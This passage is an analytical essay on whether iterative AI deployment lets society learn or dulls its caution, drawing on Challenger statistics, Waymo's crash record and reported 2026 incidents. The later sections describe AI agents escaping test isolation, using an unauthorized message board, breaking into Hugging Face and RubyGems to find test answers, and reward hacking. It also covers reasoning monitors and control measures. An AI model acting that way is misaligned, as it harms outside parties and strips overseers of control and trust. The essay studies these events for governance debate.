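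The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that nothing bad came of GPT-2 but draws a different lesson from it. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz (2025) notes that critics in 2019 wanted OpenAI to publish the whole model at once, when nobody knew what the effect would be. Releasing it in stages tested whether it was harmless while OpenAI could still withdraw it. Mowshowitz also quotes an earlier wording of OpenAI's passage, which called the caution "disproportionate" to the systems' apparent power. OpenAI now calls it "outsized" and credits the approach with producing safety lessons, which is slightly closer to Brundage's view.

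Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment for present systems but mainly disputes the assumption of continuity. He expects phase changes, points at which existing safeguards stop working or no longer match the threat, and thinks several models since GPT-2 may already have brought smaller ones. Smooth progress on a test can still have abrupt effects. While an AI system needs a person to complete the last part of a job, that person can catch its mistakes. A slightly better system may not need the person, leaving nobody in the job to catch them. Mowshowitz thinks developers who wait for visible harm before reacting to exponential growth will react too late, and that iterative deployment is worthwhile only if they use it partly "to figure out when to stop".

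Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that the method works best with very frequent releases and minor changes between them. He doubted that OpenAI's systems would always be that similar. Asking how much a particular model differs from the last one is more useful than asking whether progress is continuous in general, because a developer can check the difference and restrict access when it is large.

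OpenAI has since moved some way towards its critics. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) still defends iterative deployment, but the deployment it describes is more guarded than a public release. Internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that OpenAI's tests had missed, so the company paused access, added safeguards and then restored limited use. It now says developers must pair testing with close monitoring and the ability to pause or roll back.

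That answers part of Mowshowitz's objection, since OpenAI did use a deployment to decide when to stop. It also makes the case less like Thierer's argument, in which society as a whole learns. When use is restricted to a company, the developer learns about its model, but the public gets no practice in living with it. Giving the public that practice was one of OpenAI's reasons for release in 2025.

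### Faults that use does not reveal

All these arguments for release assume that faults eventually become visible. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth (2022) examines what happens when they don't. He accepts that trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it works well in most technical fields. He thinks humanity probably survives if this method works for AI too, so he wants safety researchers to concentrate on the cases where it fails.

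Learning through release can fail when people train a system to hide its faults. Wentworth imagines a software executive who rewards programmers for reducing error messages on a dashboard. The programmers stop the software from reporting errors, so the dashboard improves while customers have as much trouble as before. He thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's behaviour and training makes highly rated behaviour more common, has the same weakness. It fixes some problems and makes others harder to see, because training does not penalise faults that raters overlook.

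This is a serious problem for Barnett's evidence, because models would behave better in front of users whether they had really improved or their remaining faults had only become harder to notice. Barnett's reply that nobody has shown deliberate deception doesn't solve the problem, because Wentworth's mechanism doesn't require any intention to deceive.

People may also not know what to look for. In another of Wentworth's examples, an AI designs a cheap fusion generator that works as promised, and nobody thinks to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. Or the harm may take decades to appear, as with leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly but slowly poisoned people. Barnett cites cars as a technology that became safer through use, but drivers burned leaded petrol for decades during that process.

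In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, the researcher Max Harms (2025) defends a limited hope for iteration. He considers an AI of roughly human ability, trained to accept correction, and asks whether a very careful team could improve it step by step until it was reliably safe. He calls the attempt reckless and expects it to fail. He roughly guesses a 25 percent chance of ruin from a sudden jump in ability, 50 percent from hidden faults and 70 percent from confusion about the goal. If these risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11 percent. Unlike Wentworth, he does not think failure is certain, and he argues that each test the system passes is at least some evidence about what it is like inside.

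Wentworth replied that such tests often measure something other than what people think. Training can reward a system for appearing to search its own mind for faults, but it cannot directly reward the search itself. He allowed that some fields avoid this problem, for example through market feedback, if enough customers can notice when something is wrong. Andreessen's market discipline depends on the same condition, which is easy to meet when a chatbot gives a wrong train time but much harder when customers rely on the AI for a judgment they cannot check.

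## Does gradual deployment teach society or dull its caution?

If people learn about a technology by using it, they ought to worry less as safe uses accumulate. It is reasonable for a passenger to stop worrying about lifts, because lifts are safe and a long record of use is part of how we know. Thierer's and Barnett's arguments therefore imply that some of what critics call complacency, when they warn about normalization, is a reasonable response to evidence. The strength of this reply depends on how much evidence a run of safe uses provides.

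### What 24 safe flights were worth

If every flight has the same chance *p* of disaster, independent of other flights, the chance of *n* safe flights in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians commonly rule out any value of *p* that would make such a record less than 5 percent likely. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), the highest risk per flight consistent with the record at 95 percent confidence.

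| Uses in a row without disaster | Highest risk per use still open |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 24 | 12% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Space shuttles had flown 24 times before Challenger's last launch and had returned safely every time. That record ruled out a risk of one in five per flight but not one in ten. With a one-in-twenty risk of destruction per flight, there would still be about a 29 percent chance of 24 safe flights in a row.

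Some calm was still justified. Someone who first thought a 1 percent risk and a 20 percent risk equally likely should have ended up more than 99 percent sure of the lower figure. But someone undecided between 1 percent and 5 percent should have ended up only 73 percent sure of the lower figure, which is a poor reason to relax.

The calculation is also too favorable to NASA because it treats all 24 flights as alike. Only four had flown with joints at 63°F or colder, and four safe flights rule out only a risk above 53 percent. None had flown near 31°F, the temperature on the morning of the launch. The formula therefore gives no limit on the risk in those conditions, and the useful evidence was the damage to the rings.

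Releasing a new and stronger AI model is in some ways like launching Challenger on that cold morning. People have used chatbots far more often than NASA flew shuttles, and all that use is good evidence about the harms a chatbot of that ability can do. But if a model can't break into a computer, its millions of harmless conversations don't show whether it would do so if it could, so they don't count as trials for that danger. The conversations also aren't independent of each other, because every copy of a model has the same faults.

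OpenAI's claim that neighbouring systems resemble each other is a partial answer, and it has some support. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to score well on its task. Researchers saw this a decade ago in an agent that collected points in a boat-racing game instead of finishing the race. Reward hacking also contributed to OpenAI's worst incident of 2026, and OpenAI reports that the hacks it sees have grown more complex as its models have become more capable. Weak systems therefore showed what kind of fault to expect, but gave little idea of how serious it would become.

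### Telling learning from normalization

An accident-free record doesn't show whether people are right to be calm, so it helps to look at how they respond to warnings. In Vaughan's account of Challenger, engineers explained the damage to an O-ring and then tolerated more of it, but left the joint unchanged. One test of learning is therefore whether people respond to a warning by changing the design or limiting the conditions of use. The change also has to work. When NASA found that its leak check was faulty, it raised the test pressure, which caused more O-ring erosion.

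It also matters when a limit is set, because people who set one after seeing the results tend to choose one that those results satisfy. Thiokol's engineers calculated how much an O-ring could erode only after they had found erosion, and when a later ring exceeded their maximum, NASA kept flying the shuttle.

Outsiders need to see the warnings as well, because the people who accepted earlier damage have a past decision to defend. The Presidential Commission had no such decision to defend, and it found the temperature pattern in flights that NASA had already studied. Finally, people have to be able to survive the failure. Bostrom's objection to trial and error applies here, since even an organization that responds carefully to every warning may misjudge one.

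### Waymo

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, is the best recent case for learning through use. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo calculates that they had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. At those rates, its cars had about 180 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,020, a reduction of 82 percent. That is enough crashes to measure the risk directly instead of inferring it from a run of successes, as people did with the shuttle.

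The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, got a similar result from older data. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and finds 81 percent fewer injury crashes. For all crashes that a person would normally report to the police, the reduction was 68 percent. That reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix and 35 percent in San Francisco, while Austin had a slight increase, based on a small sample.

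Waymo's figures leave out freeways because it has driven too few miles on them for a comparison, and it has driven too few miles overall for a separate finding on deaths. In June 2026, Waymo recalled its cars after 13 incidents involving freeway construction zones that April and May, and kept them off highways until it had a software fix (Curry, 2026, *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*). It resumed freeway service later in the year.

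On November 5 three Waymo cars drove into an active closure on Route 101 south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from freeways, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The department noted that earlier fixes hadn't stopped the cars from entering construction zones. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in five areas across the country (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Within days it issued two recalls, one for entering closed freeway lanes and one for mishandling manual traffic control (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis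 from freeways*). The recalls covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

From June to November, the pattern looks uncomfortably like the shuttle's: a warning, a repair, a return to service, and then the same warning again. Waymo even called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". But here an outside agency could see the problem and had the power to stop the cars. It acted before anyone died, and the cars can return only once Waymo shows that its system reliably detects and responds to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

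Waymo is an awkward example for Thierer because it operates under permits. In August the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved an updated passenger safety plan for a wider service area and a new vehicle. The state can also take permits away. Cruise, a rival, lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a human operator, according to a California State Assembly paper. Much of the evidence exists because a federal order requires companies to report crashes. They don't have to report mileage, and only Waymo does so voluntarily, so IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for any other company.

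Thierer can still fairly reply that California let driverless cars onto the road before anyone could show from experience that they were safer than people. Waymo's crash rates for the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles imply that there would have been about 600 more injury crashes if the state had demanded that proof first and people had driven the roughly 150 million miles that Waymo's cars covered there. The permits limited the learning without preventing it, so the case supports trial and error but not the claim that prior approval must stop it.

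### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The loss-of-control incidents of 2026, in which AI systems took consequential actions their operators had not authorized, are a much less reassuring example. In July, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software weaknesses. It had tried to isolate them from the internet, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test answers. Roughly 700 agents took part in the attack over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), which cites an investigation by the AI evaluation group METR. The agents obtained a limited amount of private data, but OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its customers' data.

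OpenAI had warnings before the break-in. By its own account, an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using an unauthorized message board and that agents were reaching the internet. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out a shared service. Security staff blocked the weakness they knew about and rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed. The break-in followed within days, and OpenAI's security alerts didn't prompt an investigation until July 19.

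OpenAI made a local fix and decided to carry on, as NASA did before the Challenger disaster. But NASA's managers knew about the damage and had accepted it, while the leaders who handled OpenAI's July outage apparently didn't know that the message board existed, so they couldn't accept or reject the risk. This was more a failure to pass on a warning than a gradual change in what people would tolerate.

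OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it hadn't run them on these tests. It calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. It had also switched off the safeguards it uses in released products so it could measure the models' full ability. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged this in its first disclosure, on July 21.

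OpenAI responded by pausing part of the training of models it meant to release and putting its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. It now requires reasoning monitors when its more capable models have access to tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This limit, set in advance, puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue.

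According to *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), OpenAI disclosed another escape in late September and paused training for the second time in three months. This suggests that the new willingness to stop was real but that the new barriers were not yet good enough. Models from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, broke into three companies during tests that also ran without the monitoring used on the company's public versions.

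OpenAI did worst at letting outsiders see the warnings. In May, a flood of malicious uploads forced RubyGems, a public store of software packages, to suspend new registrations. Outside researchers connected the attack to OpenAI's agents only in September. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, points to their report that OpenAI had never told RubyGems it was responsible. He reasons that OpenAI either still couldn't find the attack in its own records or had found it and kept quiet, and he considers both bad. OpenAI said the agents' tasks were benign (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack*) and was investigating the report (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack*).

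Even the independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack covered only July 7 to 13, the period that OpenAI had defined as in scope (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). METR has since proposed that AI companies systematically log all such incidents and investigate the most serious in depth, according to The Decoder. If companies made these logs public, outsiders could count the incidents, as they can with Waymo's crashes.

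The incident gives little support to either side of the policy debate. Market discipline depends on customers who can leave, and Hugging Face had not chosen to take part in OpenAI's experiment. But the harm happened during a safety test of a model that OpenAI never planned to release, so a law that only required testing before release would not have prevented it and might have led to more such tests. A useful rule would have to cover how companies contain their models during testing.

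### Noticing a danger and acting on it

Supporters of gradual deployment have a separate reply to the boiling-frog warning. If AI advances in steps, people have time to notice a danger and respond before it becomes overwhelming. This follows from OpenAI's argument that release helps society adapt. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make a version of this reply about the 2026 incidents in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026). They point out that the agents' behaviour became widely known while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at covering their tracks, and add that the public reaction was fierce.

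People inside the industry noticed. A week after OpenAI's first disclosure, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training. The laws would also make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

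Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that end up serving the companies they should restrain. That suspicion is reasonable when a leading company asks for regulation, since large companies can afford compliance more easily than new ones. But the proposed wait would most burden the companies with the strongest models, including Amodei's own. And even if the proposal is self-interested, the danger it addresses could be real.

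Voters reacted too, siding against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in November, by CNBC's count as reported by Political Wire. Opponents mainly cited utility bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B, all of which people can notice at home. The votes show that the public will resist parts of the AI industry, but they reveal little about whether people have noticed a growing risk of losing control of AI.

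The measures that followed were mostly voluntary. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed with the White House to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Anthropic also delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that expects very rapid AI progress, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

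Unlike the frog in the story, people reacted quickly in 2026, but they were reacting to a break-in with a date and a victim. The story has no such event, and the slow loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe may never produce one. Their other claim, that people might notice a problem and still fail to stop it, fits the year's events better. An open letter appeared about a week after the disclosure, but more than four months later the main response was a set of promises.

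The argument from gradual change also depends on the public seeing the steps. Axios reported on November 24 that Anthropic and OpenAI both held models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had proved hard to contain or control in internal tests. Employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If companies did so, progress might look smooth to their employees while the public saw a long quiet period followed by a jump. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Hugging Face had already learned this from a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

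### Resilience as a middle course

Kapoor and Narayanan take a position between those who saw the incidents as a crisis for AI alignment and those who blamed ordinary carelessness about security. They think known precautions would have prevented the Hugging Face attack but won't be enough as agents improve. They would spend more on control, meaning methods that limit what an agent can do regardless of its goals, and would make companies liable for their agents' actions. They also admit that in their earlier work they paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

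They argue more broadly for resilience, much as Wildavsky understood it. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that restricting the release of powerful models gains a few months at most, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones. They would rather help hospitals, schools and power companies find weaknesses in their software, and screen orders for synthetic biological material. As a precedent, they cite automated tools that have long found software flaws at a scale no person could match. Attackers and defenders could both download these tools freely, but defenders knew their own systems better and got more use out of the tools.

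This programme depends heavily on governments, and Kapoor and Narayanan call the policy response so far "underwhelming". They blame the difficulty of getting many agencies to legislate, spend and cooperate. That admission weakens their case, because restrictions can look attractive when governments can't manage anything more complicated.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which the AI Futures Project wrote before these incidents, argues against their general outlook. The group accepts that progress may be continuous but denies that this makes it manageable. The face of Mount Everest is continuous too, the group writes, "But you still wouldn't want to ski down it." It expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, which could leave little time for the slow work of strengthening institutions. It also argues that the most aggressive users, rather than cautious ones such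 as hospitals, will determine how fast AI spreads.

The record supports the AI Futures Project on that last point, since the developers themselves ran some of their strongest models with safeguards off. Kapoor and Narayanan can answer that the resulting harm was small and that people found out. How much time their approach has to work depends on how fast AI advances from here, and the incidents don't settle the two sides' disagreement about that.

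The two sides could agree on a short delay. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that well-run evaluations before release could give defenders time to prepare, and a few months is long enough to repair a lot of software. But defenders can use that time only if they know what the next model can do, and when a company keeps its strongest model to itself, they may first learn of its abilities from an attack.
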